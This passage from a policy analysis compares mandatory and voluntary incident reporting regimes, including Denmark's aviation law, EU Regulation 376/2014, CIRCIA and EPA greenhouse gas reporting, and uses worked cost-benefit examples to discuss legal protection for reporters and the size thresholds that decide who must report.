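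None of the four cases clearly shows firms demanding that the law bind their rivals. The companies that commented on CIRCIA mostly wanted it to cover less. In theory, firms have a strong motive to want a mandate. In the earlier example of four airlines sharing a confidential pool, an airline that had been reporting alone would be $6 million better off if a law forced everyone to take part. A firm may also want rules that put its competitors at a disadvantage. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, observes that firms sometimes act early to encourage such rules. For example, a large company with a compliance department might welcome a duty that a small one can barely afford.

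Deadlines did little to make reporting mandatory. Britain's 2013 deadline passed without consequence because it was only a statement of intent by a government that then lost power. The 2015 Act looked firmer, but Personnel Today's *Gender pay gap reporting draft legislation examined* noted that ministers had not yet brought the relevant provision into force when they published draft regulations. CISA missed a deadline that was in force, and the only result was that companies continued not to report.

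The TSA's first pipeline directive, by contrast, would have lapsed if an oversight board had not ratified it within 90 days, and the board did so in 37. Missing the CIRCIA deadline, however, suited many of the companies waiting for the rule. A review clause for a voluntary scheme would probably work better on the pipeline model, with a duty that takes effect automatically on a set date unless the government decides otherwise.

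The list of triggers also leaves out changes of government. A new government in Britain postponed compulsory pay reporting after 2010, and the United States loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025 after a change of administration. Neither change of government had much to do with how well the existing arrangements were working.

### Existing powers and new statutes

Agencies that already had the power to impose a duty moved faster. The TSA had a duty in force 20 days after the Colonial announcement, and NHTSA's order took effect within weeks of its issue. CIRCIA has taken years because Congress first had to pass it and CISA then had to settle who and what it covered. Dramatic events alone don't explain the difference, since the Colonial attack preceded both the pipeline directive and CIRCIA.

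An existing legal power does not guarantee quick action. The TSA left its power unused from 2007 to 2021. British ministers did not bring section 78 into force until August 2016, six years after Parliament approved it, and the regulations then needed a vote in both Houses before they could take effect. But a government that already has the power does not need to assemble a majority for a new statute when it wants to act.

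Duties imposed by an agency also seem easier to reverse. NHTSA loosened its order in 2025 without Congress, and could presumably have withdrawn it, while repealing CIRCIA's basic duty would take another Act of Congress. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of one order that an agency partly loosened. Agencies can also tighten duties quickly under the same kind of authority, as the TSA did when it made its pipeline requirements stricter within two months by issuing a second directive.

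Delay can also weaken a statute without repeal. Until CISA finishes its rule, nobody has to report under CIRCIA, and companies that dislike it have gained more from the delay than carmakers gained from the 2025 amendments. Congress could have avoided this by writing a simple reporting duty into the Act, to apply from a fixed date until CISA replaced it with a more detailed one. The simple duty would have been cruder and might have led to some of the excess reporting that companies complained about.

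### Why a weak threat produces a weak scheme

Firms often join voluntary schemes because they expect something worse if they refuse. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave the standard economic model of this, for pollution. A regulator offers a firm an agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a mandate, with probability p. The firm accepts when

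cost of the voluntary scheme ≤ p × cost of the mandate.

If a mandate would cost a firm $10 million and has a 30% chance of becoming law, the firm will accept any voluntary scheme that costs up to $3 million. If the chance falls to 5%, that limit falls to $500,000.

The same reasoning applies to how demanding the scheme can be. Suppose an invented rail company, Marlow Freight, has about 100 near misses a year. Investigating and reporting each one costs it $20,000 under a mandate that prescribes forms and deadlines, but $10,000 under a voluntary scheme that lets it choose its own methods. The first report is worth about $60,000 to the public, and each further one is worth $1,000 less because later reports increasingly repeat what earlier ones showed. A sensible legislature would require 40 reports, since each report after that is worth no more than the $20,000 it costs. The mandate would cost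 Marlow $800,000 a year.

The regulator should reject any voluntary agreement that does less good than it could expect from leaving the matter to the legislature. Forty compulsory reports would be worth $800,000 more than they cost, so if a law has a 50% chance of passing, the regulator should insist on a scheme with a net benefit of at least $400,000.

| Chance of a law | Marlow's expected cost if it refuses | Most reports Marlow will agree to | Fewest the regulator should accept |
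|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 25% | $200,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | $400,000 | 40 | 9 |
| 80% | $640,000 | 64 | 16 |

If the chance of a law is 10%, Marlow will agree to at most 8 reports, a fifth of what the law would require. The regulator should accept as few as two, because the likely alternative is no reporting at all. If the chance is 80%, the regulator could ask for 50 reports, the number at which another voluntary report stops being worth its cost, and Marlow would agree. The public would then do better than under the mandate, with more reports at a lower cost for each. The number agreed within these limits depends on who bargains better. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, finding that a more likely law usually brings a stronger agreement, and that a sufficiently likely one makes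 the ideal outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Some evidence from pollution control suggests that firms respond to threats of this kind. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the owners of 46 power plants for breaching emissions rules. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) estimated each plant's risk of being sued from features such as its past emissions. Just before the lawsuits, a risk one standard deviation higher was associated with a drop in emissions of about 10%. However, these owners feared the enforcement of an existing law, which is a more definite threat than a bill that might never pass.

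The model's results are less encouraging when there are several firms. If a legislature will act against a whole industry, one firm's decision to join only slightly changes the odds of a law, and the free-rider problem returns. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part, while the rest benefit for free. Those participating firms have the most reason to ask for a law that binds everybody. They may not be the firms a regulator most needs to hear from, because the best performers are the most likely to join a voluntary programme, according to the SRCC notes.

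Segerson and Miceli also treat p, the chance of a law, as fixed, but a firm can try to lower it. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that has to spend effort to get a law passed and makes less effort when the law would achieve less. A firm can exploit this by making a modest improvement before anyone asks. If Marlow voluntarily starts sending 10 reports a year at a cost of $100,000, they are worth $450,000 more than they cost. A law requiring 40 would then add only $350,000 to the net benefit instead of $800,000, so a quarter of the reporting removes more than half of the case for a law. If the chance of a law drops from 50% to 30% as a result, Marlow's total expected cost falls from $400,000 to $310,000, including the cost of the 10 reports.

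Fleckinger and Glachant find that a firm's early voluntary action leaves society better off if the regulator can only legislate, but worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, because the firm has weakened the threat of legislation behind that agreement. On this view, a regulator that receives an unprompted offer of safety reports should welcome them but keep preparing the law.

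In all of these models, the regulator can tell whether a firm has kept its promise, but Marlow could agree to report 40 near misses, send only the 10 least embarrassing and say there were no others. Think, Act, Report had a simpler version of this problem, because an employer could sign up, get the publicity and publish nothing. While section 78 was unused, the employer also had little reason to expect a law.

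## Confidentiality and legal protection under compulsory reporting

A legal duty to report does not by itself make reports honest. Marlow Freight, the invented rail company, could still leave out its most embarrassing near misses under a mandate. Some critics of compulsory reporting argue that it makes people less candid than a voluntary scheme would.

### The candour argument

People who make mistakes at work fear punishment. Requiring them to report those mistakes increases the fear, because they must give evidence against themselves to someone who can punish them. They then hide what they can and say little about the rest. So, the argument goes, a regulator will learn less from mandatory reporting than from voluntary reporting.

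Fear of the consequences does stop people from reporting. Pilots would not report to the FAA in 1975, even when it offered to waive penalties. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the same problem in 2000 among Danish air traffic controllers, who did not report aircraft flying too close together, particularly when the controllers themselves were partly at fault.

But people sometimes report despite their fear. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an anonymous organisation with 400 front-line operators for two years. At first, operators reported their errors to a line manager, who usually reprimanded or retrained them. They had little choice, because colleagues would otherwise report them and the consequences could be worse. They confessed readily but disclosed very little, since a quick admission of "human error"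 ended the matter. One operator said he had not told the truth about an incident and that his manager had encouraged this. Reynard expected compulsion to produce superficial reports like these.

About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators instead. Operators then sent more reports, with more useful detail. They said they did so mainly because they could now "make a difference", rather than because the punishments had stopped. The study covers one organisation and gives no counts, and its authors were closely involved with the new team. Still, it suggests that legal protection may achieve little if nobody acts on the reports.

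The candour argument has a weak step, because a duty to report makes people more afraid of punishment only if someone can use the report against them. Suppose a controller makes a mistake, and she would lose $3,000 in pay if her employer punished her for it. There is a 10% chance that the employer will find out even if she doesn't report it. If it does and reporting is compulsory, she would also pay a $5,000 fine for not reporting.

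| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no protection | $3,000 | $300 |
| Compulsory, no protection | $3,000 | $800 |
| Voluntary, employer cannot use the report | $300 | $300 |
| Compulsory, employer cannot use the report | $300 | $800 |
| Compulsory, full immunity for reported mistakes | $0 | $800 |

Without protection, she does better by staying silent, even if the law requires her to report. The fine would have to exceed $27,000 to change that. If the employer cannot use her report but can still punish her on other evidence, a voluntary scheme gives her no financial reason either to report or to stay silent. A legal duty then makes reporting the better choice. The example assumes that her report doesn't lead the employer to other evidence, which may be optimistic in a small workplace.

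### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish pilots used to send their regulator voluntary reports that had no legal protection. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) gives the regulator's own account of what happened when freedom-of-information law forced it to reveal the reports' contents in 1997. Operators complained, and the accident investigation body stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996. Reporting was still voluntary, so compulsion cannot explain the fall, which probably resulted from the loss of confidentiality.

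In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members did not report incidents. A parliamentary committee took up the matter, and Parliament voted unanimously to change the law. The new reporting system took effect in August 2001, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

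Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must now report specified events and can be fined if they don't. In return, people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over the event. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity outside the body that handles the reports is an offence, and the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An employer can still retrain a controller or take her off duty if her competence has slipped, but only for safety, not as punishment.

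The duty to report also makes it riskier to stay silent about a mistake. If a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close together, the pilots have to report it, and the controller is protected only if she reports it too. In the earlier example, the pilots' duty to report would raise the chance of discovery well above 10%.

The best-known result comes from *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group. It reports that controllers sent 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase greatly overstates the change in behaviour. In the same guide, reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Apparently all 15 earlier reports were of this kind, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold. The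 other 930 or so reports concerned different events, and the new rules covered many minor ones, such as equipment faults and departures from procedure.

Flight reports from pilots offer a better comparison because they existed before the law. Denmark says they rose by more than 75%, but the 1997 disclosures had probably lowered the starting figure. If flight reports stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of that level. Some of the apparent gain may therefore be a recovery from the effects of the disclosures.

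Denmark also changed several things at once. The air traffic control provider, Naviair, briefed its controllers, introduced electronic reporting and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists. Controllers heard back when their report arrived and again when the analysis was finished. The report counts therefore can't separate the effect of the duty to report from the effects of immunity and these improvements. They do show that people can keep reporting under a duty when protection comes with it. The increase lasted beyond the launch. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

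The number of reports is weak evidence of their candour, but the regulator found them useful. Christensen describes an analysis of runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it should not be. The incursions mainly involved leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002, and reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen calls this a gradual improvement, which it probably was, though greater awareness may have caused the early rise and weaker reporting may partly explain the later fall.

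### Two channels in European law

A 2003 directive required EU countries to run compulsory aviation reporting systems but gave reporters only weak protection. People still feared repercussions for reporting, according to a 2012 assessment cited in the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015.

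The regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, engineers, controllers, ground handlers and certain other staff must report listed events that may pose a significant risk. They must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their organisation then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority. Organisations, national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency must also run voluntary systems for events and people the mandatory rules don't cover.

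An airline must therefore provide a voluntary channel, but its staff need not use it. If a cleaner chooses to report something that may be a safety risk, the airline must pass the details on. This requirement addresses a weakness of the American company schemes, where an airline might keep an embarrassing report to itself.

The protection follows what the regulation calls a "just culture", which tolerates honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. Authorities should not take action over an unintentional breach that they learn of only through a report. They cannot use the report against the reporter, or anyone it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Employers cannot penalise staff for what it contains either. The protection has several limits:

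- It excludes wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk.
- National criminal law can override it, so a prosecutor may still bring a case.
- Injured people can still sue under national law.
- People who deliberately fail to report an event lose their protection if someone else's report mentions them.
- A "reporter" is a natural person, so the protections for reporters do not extend to the airline that employs them.

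Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. Its version, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, lets a minister extend the ban on using reports so that it covers civil and criminal proceedings.

Criminal law is probably the most worrying gap in legal protection for staff, because a safety regulator cannot promise what a prosecutor will do. Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, warned that unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture with few reports. The regulation requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will handle reports, but the European Commission found that only a limited number of countries had done so. Eleven countries had not designated a body to enforce the protection of staff. Organisations removed names from reports, but colleagues in small organisations could still work out from the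 circumstances who was involved.

Despite these failings, reporting rose in every part of aviation that the regulation covered. The European Commission compared reports from 2015 to 2019 with a forecast, based on earlier trends and air traffic, of reporting without the regulation, and found more reports than forecast. Reports were also about 10% more complete. Reporting was already compulsory under the previous directive, so compulsion alone can't explain the difference. But the regulation combined better protection with clearer lists of reportable events and new voluntary systems, so the evaluation cannot show how much each contributed. It also could not establish whether the extra reports prevented accidents.

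### Serious and minor events in American hospitals

The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, proposed a different combination in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended a two-part scheme:

| | Events | Purpose | Treatment of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
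| Compulsory part, run by the states | Deaths and serious harm | Holding hospitals to account | Public disclosure of serious harm found to result from error |
| Voluntary part | Minor harm and near misses | Learning | Confidential, with protection from use in lawsuits |

Denmark gave its strongest protection to people it required to report, whereas the institute wanted to protect those who reported voluntarily and leave the mandatory reports largely open. The institute accepted that people would be somewhat less candid about the worst events, because patients and families had a claim to know about them. Its scheme also had separate systems for learning and accountability, which Wei and Heim suggest may be necessary for a regulator that wants both.

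In 2005 Congress created organisations to which hospitals could report voluntarily and in confidence, and protected those reports from use in most lawsuits. It did not create a compulsory national system, so the duty to report serious harm still depended on state law.

Two 2012 studies by the inspector general of the federal health department tested how many harmful events incident reporting systems captured. Doctors had found about 300 such events in the records of 780 Medicare patients, most of them elderly, who left hospital in October 2008. The inspectors checked whether the hospitals' own incident systems contained these events and estimated that staff had reported only 14%. In about six cases in ten, hospital managers said that staff probably had not thought of the event as something to report.

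The inspectors also estimated that 12% of harmful events met a state's legal criteria for reporting, but that hospitals had reported only 1% to the state. On those figures, hospitals reported about one in twelve of the events they were legally required to report. The estimate is rough because it rests on very few cases, but the shortfall is too large to dismiss. The inspectors thought hospitals were more likely to have missed the events than knowingly withheld them.

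The candour argument depends on people knowing that they have something to hide. A nurse who regards an infection as an ordinary complication won't report it, however strong the duty or the immunity. Christensen lists fear as one influence on reporting, along with training, ease of use and whether people see any benefit in reporting. Hospitals could have found many more of the missing events by checking a sample of patient records, as the inspectors did.

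### Protecting companies that report

The Danish and European rules mainly protect individuals. CIRCIA, the 2022 American law on cyberattacks, offers protection to companies, which have to worry about customers' lawsuits as well as regulators. It gives a company that reports an attack to CISA four main protections:

- **Public records.** The report is exempt from disclosure under federal and state freedom-of-information laws.
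- **Enforcement.** Federal, state and local authorities generally cannot use information obtained solely through the report to regulate or penalise the company. An exception applies if an authority lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.
- **Litigation.** Nobody can sue the company for submitting the report. Claimants cannot obtain the report, or documents created solely to prepare it, or use them as evidence in court.
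- **Legal privilege.** Submitting the report does not waive legal privilege or the protection of trade secrets.

These rules protect the report rather than the underlying facts. If an attacker steals customers' data, the customers can still sue and demand the company's security logs, because the company did not create those solely for the report. A regulator can also investigate using evidence it gets from other sources.

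If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand. If the response suggests wrongdoing, CISA can pass it to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a reason to report before anyone asks. Voluntary reports receive the same protections as compulsory ones, so a company that is unsure whether an attack qualifies can report it safely. How well this works in practice is unknown, because the reporting duty had not taken effect by early September 2026.

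### Does protection shield the negligent?

A safe harbour can let careless people escape punishment by filing a report, and it may weaken deterrence because people who can erase a penalty have less reason to avoid the mistake. In the example of the controller, full immunity reduces the expected cost of her mistake from $300 to zero. Under the voluntary scheme without protection, however, she would have stayed silent, and the regulator would have had a 90% chance of missing the mistake. With immunity, the regulator gives up a small deterrent but learns about the mistake.

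Legal protection usually excludes people who were grossly negligent, concealed what happened or reported too late. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network guide that aviation organisations judged only about 10% of actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. Excluding culpable actions would still leave most people protected. But people have to decide whether to report before they know whether they will be protected, so a vague exclusion can deter the innocent as well.

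In the early 2000s, New Zealand's aviation regulator ran a compulsory reporting system and in practice punished only recklessness, but the law also made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this was why many people in aviation hesitated to report. It wanted Parliament to change the law, because a promise of leniency depended on the discretion of whoever ran the agency.

Denying legal protection to people who conceal an event is easier to justify, because it gives them another reason to report. Deadlines are harder to set. Without one, people can wait to see whether anyone noticed the event, but a person who misses a strict deadline has no legal incentive left to report. The EU counts the time from when the person becomes aware of the event, which avoids penalising those who could not have reported sooner. Partial protection for late reports would also help, though it would encourage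 some people to delay.

The case for immunity is weaker for companies than for individuals. Punishing a controller for a slip may do little to prevent the next one, because slips are rarely deliberate. But a company chooses how much to spend on safety, and the prospect of fines and lawsuits gives it a reason to spend more. CIRCIA keeps most of that incentive because it protects the report but not the underlying facts.

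Customers who don't know that an attack harmed them cannot demand its logs, so a confidential report can protect the company in practice even when the law allows them to sue. A separate duty to notify the people affected would solve much of this problem without making the report public.

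## How size thresholds are chosen and changed

The legal protections in CIRCIA help only the companies the law covers, and CISA has proposed to leave out most small businesses. Many other reporting laws also exempt small organisations, usually because of cost. A company that must report needs someone who knows the rules, a way of gathering the facts and time to fill in the form. Much of that cost is the same for a company with 40 staff as for one with 40,000. But the value of a company's reports rises with its share of the risk, so below a certain size reporting costs more than the information is worth.

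Suppose that reports from a whole industry would be worth V dollars a year and that reporting costs each firm F dollars. If a firm accounts for a share s of the industry's risk, its reports are worth about s × V, and the law should cover it when

s × V ≥ F.

A regulator rarely knows a firm's share of the risk in advance, so it uses something easier to measure, such as staff or output.

### Coverage in an industry of ten firms

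Coverage is the share of the total risk or activity that organisations above a size threshold account for. In a hypothetical industry, ten firms together handle 100,000 tonnes of solvent a year. The largest handles 40,000 tonnes, and the others handle 22,000, 13,000, 8,000, 6,000, 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000. Larkfield Solvents, the company with the faulty valve, handles 2,000 tonnes. Reporting costs each firm $50,000 a year, and a full set of reports would be worth $1 million.

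If risk is proportional to tonnage, a firm's reports are worth $10 for each tonne it handles, so they are worth their cost if it handles at least 5,000 tonnes.

| Cutoff (tonnes a year) | Firms that must report | Coverage | Value of reports minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 62% | $520,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 75% | $600,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 89% | $640,000 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 98% | $580,000 |
| None | 10 | 100% | $500,000 |

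Abolishing the 5,000-tonne cutoff would double the number required to report to gain the last 11% of coverage. This is typical of industries where a few firms do most of the business.

The answer changes if small firms are more dangerous for their size. Suppose the big firms have modern plants and several of the small ones have old valves. The firms' shares of serious leaks, from the largest firm to the smallest, are 20%, 12%, 8%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 3% and 2%. Larkfield, with 2% of the tonnage, has as many serious leaks as the largest firm.

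| Cutoff (tonnes a year) | Firms that must report | Coverage of leaks | Value of reports minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 32% | $220,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 40% | $250,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 95% | $550,000 |
| None | 10 | 100% | $500,000 |

The 5,000-tonne cutoff still covers 89% of the solvent but only half of the leaks, and the best cutoff falls to 2,000 tonnes. Exempt firms don't send reports, so the regulator would have to learn this from other sources, such as hospital admissions or a random sample of inspections. It could then lower the cutoff for everyone, or keep it and add a second test that requires any site with old valves to report.

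### Annual emissions

Greenhouse gases are an easy case for a size threshold because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so a factory's emissions measure both its size and its share of the problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally requires a facility to report its emissions if they reach 25,000 tonnes a year, counting other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

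EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) compared four cutoffs:

| Cutoff (tonnes a year) | Facilities that must report | Share of US emissions they release directly | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54,229 | 56% | $398 million |
| 10,000 | 16,718 | 55% | $160 million |
| 25,000 | 10,152 | 54% | $132 million |
| 100,000 | 6,269 | 53% | $88 million |

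Lowering EPA's cutoff from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes would have added 6,566 facilities and cost 83 cents for each extra tonne reported, compared with an average of 3 cents per tonne at 25,000. Lowering it further to 1,000 tonnes would have added another 37,511 facilities, at about $3.65 for each extra tonne.

These estimates look rough. If each of the 6,566 facilities emitted at least 10,000 tonnes, together they would emit at least 66 million tonnes, but EPA counted only 34 million. The case against the lower cutoff still holds, because even if all of them emitted just under 25,000 tonnes, they would account for only 2.3% of national emissions.

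The same table could support a higher cutoff. At 100,000 tonnes, 38% fewer facilities would have reported, and EPA would have lost only about 2% of the direct emissions it expected to be reported. In the final rule, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), EPA rejected this option because it would have left large gaps in some industries. The agency's cost estimates show no lead producers reporting at that level. A cutoff with high coverage of the whole economy can therefore leave a regulator without reports from an industry it may later write rules for.

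EPA also chose 25,000 for practical reasons. Most state programmes already used that figure or a lower one, and using a single threshold let the agency compare industries. Most facilities were well above or well below the threshold, so its exact level made little difference to them.

Large sites directly release only about half of the country's emissions. Much of the rest comes from small sources such as cars and homes. EPA covered these by requiring suppliers of fuel and industrial gases to report the emissions their products would cause. This raised coverage to about 85% without requiring the small sources themselves to report. Some emissions count twice, as when a supplier reports gas that a factory also reports burning, but EPA accepted this because it prepares a separate national inventory.

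A threshold also costs the organisations below it money, because they have to find out that they are exempt. EPA (2014) expected about 30,000 facilities to need to estimate their emissions, of which roughly 10,100 would be covered. The other 20,000 or so would spend a little under $900 each on the estimate, for a total of $17 million, or 13% of the programme's first-year cost.

### Staff, turnover and users

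Staff numbers and turnover are easy to check because companies already record both. Lawmakers often copy thresholds from older laws, so the thresholds may have little to do with the risk the new law addresses.

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health, to report significant incidents. It generally covers those with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and total assets above €10 million. These thresholds come from a 2003 definition of small firms, which the EU uses to decide who qualifies for financial aid and lighter rules.

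A common size threshold makes coverage more consistent across countries. Under NIS2's 2016 predecessor, each country identified its own essential operators. The European Commission found in 2019 that the totals ranged from 20 in one country to more than 10,000 in another, a gap that differences in population could not explain.

But a cyberattack on a small firm can do serious damage if many others depend on it. NIS2 therefore covers some organisations whatever their size, including telecoms network operators, the registries that run internet domains such as .fr, and any firm that is a country's only provider of an essential service. These exceptions serve the same purpose as the old-valve test in the solvent example.

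The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, also from 2022, requires companies to report periodically on matters such as emissions and working conditions. An earlier law covered banks, insurers and listed companies with more than 500 staff, about 11,700 in all. Investors complained that it left out too many businesses. The new directive extended the duty to any company that met two of three tests: 250 staff, €40 million in turnover and €20 million in assets. It also covered most smaller listed companies, bringing the total to about 50,000. The three tests came from EU accounting law, where they define a large company.

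Measuring size by number of employees makes more sense for reporting on working conditions than on pollution, since a cement works with 200 employees can emit far more than a consultancy with 2,000. An investor who wants to compare companies may still prefer a threshold that requires both to report.

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its threshold on the number of users. Its heaviest duties, including independent audits and yearly assessments of the risks a service poses to society, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Lawmakers reasoned that the harm a platform can do, for example by spreading false information before an election, depends on how many people it reaches. Wikipedia was among the first 19 services listed in 2023. A threshold based on staff or profit might well have excluded it, since it is run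 by a charity with only several hundred staff.

The EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of its population, is a judgment, and a platform's influence does not change suddenly when it reaches that number. Users are also harder to count than staff. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only people who saw the other sellers' goods should count. In 2025 an EU court ruled against Zalando because it could not show which users had seen them.

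### CIRCIA's combined test

CISA's 2024 proposal uses business size and sector criteria together. A company in one of America's 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report cyber incidents if it met either of two tests:

- **Size.** It is larger than the federal government's definition of a small business in its industry. The limit is a number of staff, typically between 100 and 1,500, or an amount of annual revenue, up to about $47 million.
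- **Sector.** It meets a criterion for its sector, whatever its size. For example, a water system qualifies if it serves more than 3,300 people, and a hospital qualifies if it has at least 100 beds.

A water utility with 30 staff and 20,000 customers would fall below the size threshold but would still have to report. A large hotel chain would have to report because it is large and belongs to the commercial facilities sector, even though few people would call a hotel's booking system critical to the nation.

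CISA estimated that its proposal would cover 316,244 entities. An organisation is covered if it meets either the size test or the sector test, so each test adds to the total. Requiring both would have produced a much shorter list, but it would have dropped a small water utility that meets only the sector test as well as a hotel chain that meets only the size test. The sector test is better for protecting essential services, although it requires CISA to know in advance which small organisations matter. The size test is a backstop for organisations CISA has failed to think of, but it also brings in many reports from companies whose failure would mainly affect themselves. Critics who said the proposal covered too many companies had a fair point, particularly about the size test.

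### Thresholds that fall in planned phases

Some governments start with the largest organisations and announce when smaller ones will follow. In October 2021 Britain began requiring the trustees of occupational pension schemes with at least £5 billion in assets to assess the risks climate change posed to their investments and publish a yearly report. A year later it lowered the threshold to £1 billion. The government expected the two phases together to cover more than 70% of pension assets while exempting the great majority of schemes, most of which are small. It left any further extension to a later review.

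Phasing in the requirement, starting with the largest firms, lets the regulator find mistakes in its forms and guidance while it has few reporters to deal with, and most of the coverage still arrives early. Large schemes can pay for advisers, and smaller ones can copy what they produce. In the solvent industry, a first phase limited to the two largest firms would provide 62% of coverage by tonnage.

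Pension assets rise and fall with the markets, so a scheme near the threshold could move in and out of the reporting duty every year. Britain prevents this by setting a lower threshold for leaving, so a scheme can stop reporting only when its assets fall below £500 million. EPA instead lets a facility stop reporting after five years below 25,000 tonnes. Either method keeps a continuous record for each reporter and reduces the incentive to dip briefly below a threshold to escape reporting.

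Inflation also lowers the real value of a threshold set in money, which pushes more companies over it. For this reason, the EU raised the financial limits in its accounting law by about a quarter in 2023, which took the sustainability directive's tests to €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population changes enough, so that it stays at about 10% of the population. Thresholds for AI developers that depend on computing power also become easier to cross over time, because computing power gets cheaper.

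### A threshold that rose under pressure

The sustainability directive was also meant to take effect in phases. Companies already covered by the older law would report on the 2024 financial year, other large companies on 2025, and smaller listed companies on 2026. Only the first group had started reporting when the EU changed the plan.

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission that named heavy reporting duties as a cause of Europe's weak competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the directive to companies with more than 1,000 staff that also exceeded one of the two financial limits. It expected this to exempt about 80% of the companies covered. Two months later the EU postponed the second and third phases by two years to allow time for negotiations.

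The final version, adopted in early 2026, was narrower still. It covers companies with more than 1,000 staff and more than €450 million in turnover, which leaves out roughly nine in ten of those covered in 2022. Much of the change comes from requiring companies to pass both tests. A manufacturer with 1,200 staff and €300 million in turnover met the 2022 tests and would have met the Commission's proposed ones, but is now exempt because its turnover is too low.

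Supporters of raising the threshold argued that the reports were expensive and that smaller companies had to answer too many questions from larger customers who needed data for their own reports. The European Central Bank warned that a narrower law would leave banks and supervisors with less information about climate risk. Both points are sound, and a cost-benefit comparison like the one for solvents could have weighed them. But lawmakers raised the threshold from 250 staff to 1,000 within four years with little new evidence of the reports' value, since most of the companies concerned had never filed one.

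A long phase-in gives companies time to lobby as well as prepare. Those still waiting for a duty to begin have the most to gain from stopping it and have little invested in the system. The pension rules reached their second phase after a year, but the directive's later phases had not begun when political opinion turned.

### Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States

American greenhouse gas reporting began as a voluntary scheme. A 1992 energy law created a registry at the Department of Energy, known as 1605(b) after the section that established it. In the early years, companies could report only the projects that had cut their emissions and leave out their total emissions. According to EPA, some voluntary programmes, including 1605(b), used a threshold of 10,000 tonnes. EPA considered the same threshold for its mandatory programme before choosing 25,000.

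In a spending act for 2008, Congress told EPA to require emissions reporting "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy". Congress was debating limits on emissions at the time and was not responding to an accident. EPA designed the programme to supply data for whatever policy followed, from a carbon tax to tradable permits. The agency received about 16,800 comments on its proposal, issued the final rule in October 2009, four months late, and required facilities to start collecting data in 2010.

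The programme grew to cover 47 types of source, including oil and gas. The 2009 rule also covered emissions from livestock manure, but Congress barred EPA from spending money to collect reports on them, so livestock farms above the threshold have never had to file.

In 2022 Congress created a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities that reported emissions above the 25,000-tonne threshold. Facilities that crossed the threshold could now owe money as well as having to report. To calculate the charge fairly, EPA had to ask for more detailed measurements, which made reporting more expensive. In July 2025 a new Congress postponed the charge until 2034.

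Two months later EPA proposed to end reporting for every industry except oil and gas, and to suspend it for most of that industry until 2034. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) gives two legal reasons. The first is that the Clean Air Act lets the agency collect information only for certain purposes, such as writing or enforcing rules, and that most of these reports serve none of them. The second is that, even if EPA may collect the data, it doesn't have to and no longer thinks it necessary. In announcing the proposal, EPA (2025) said the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment".

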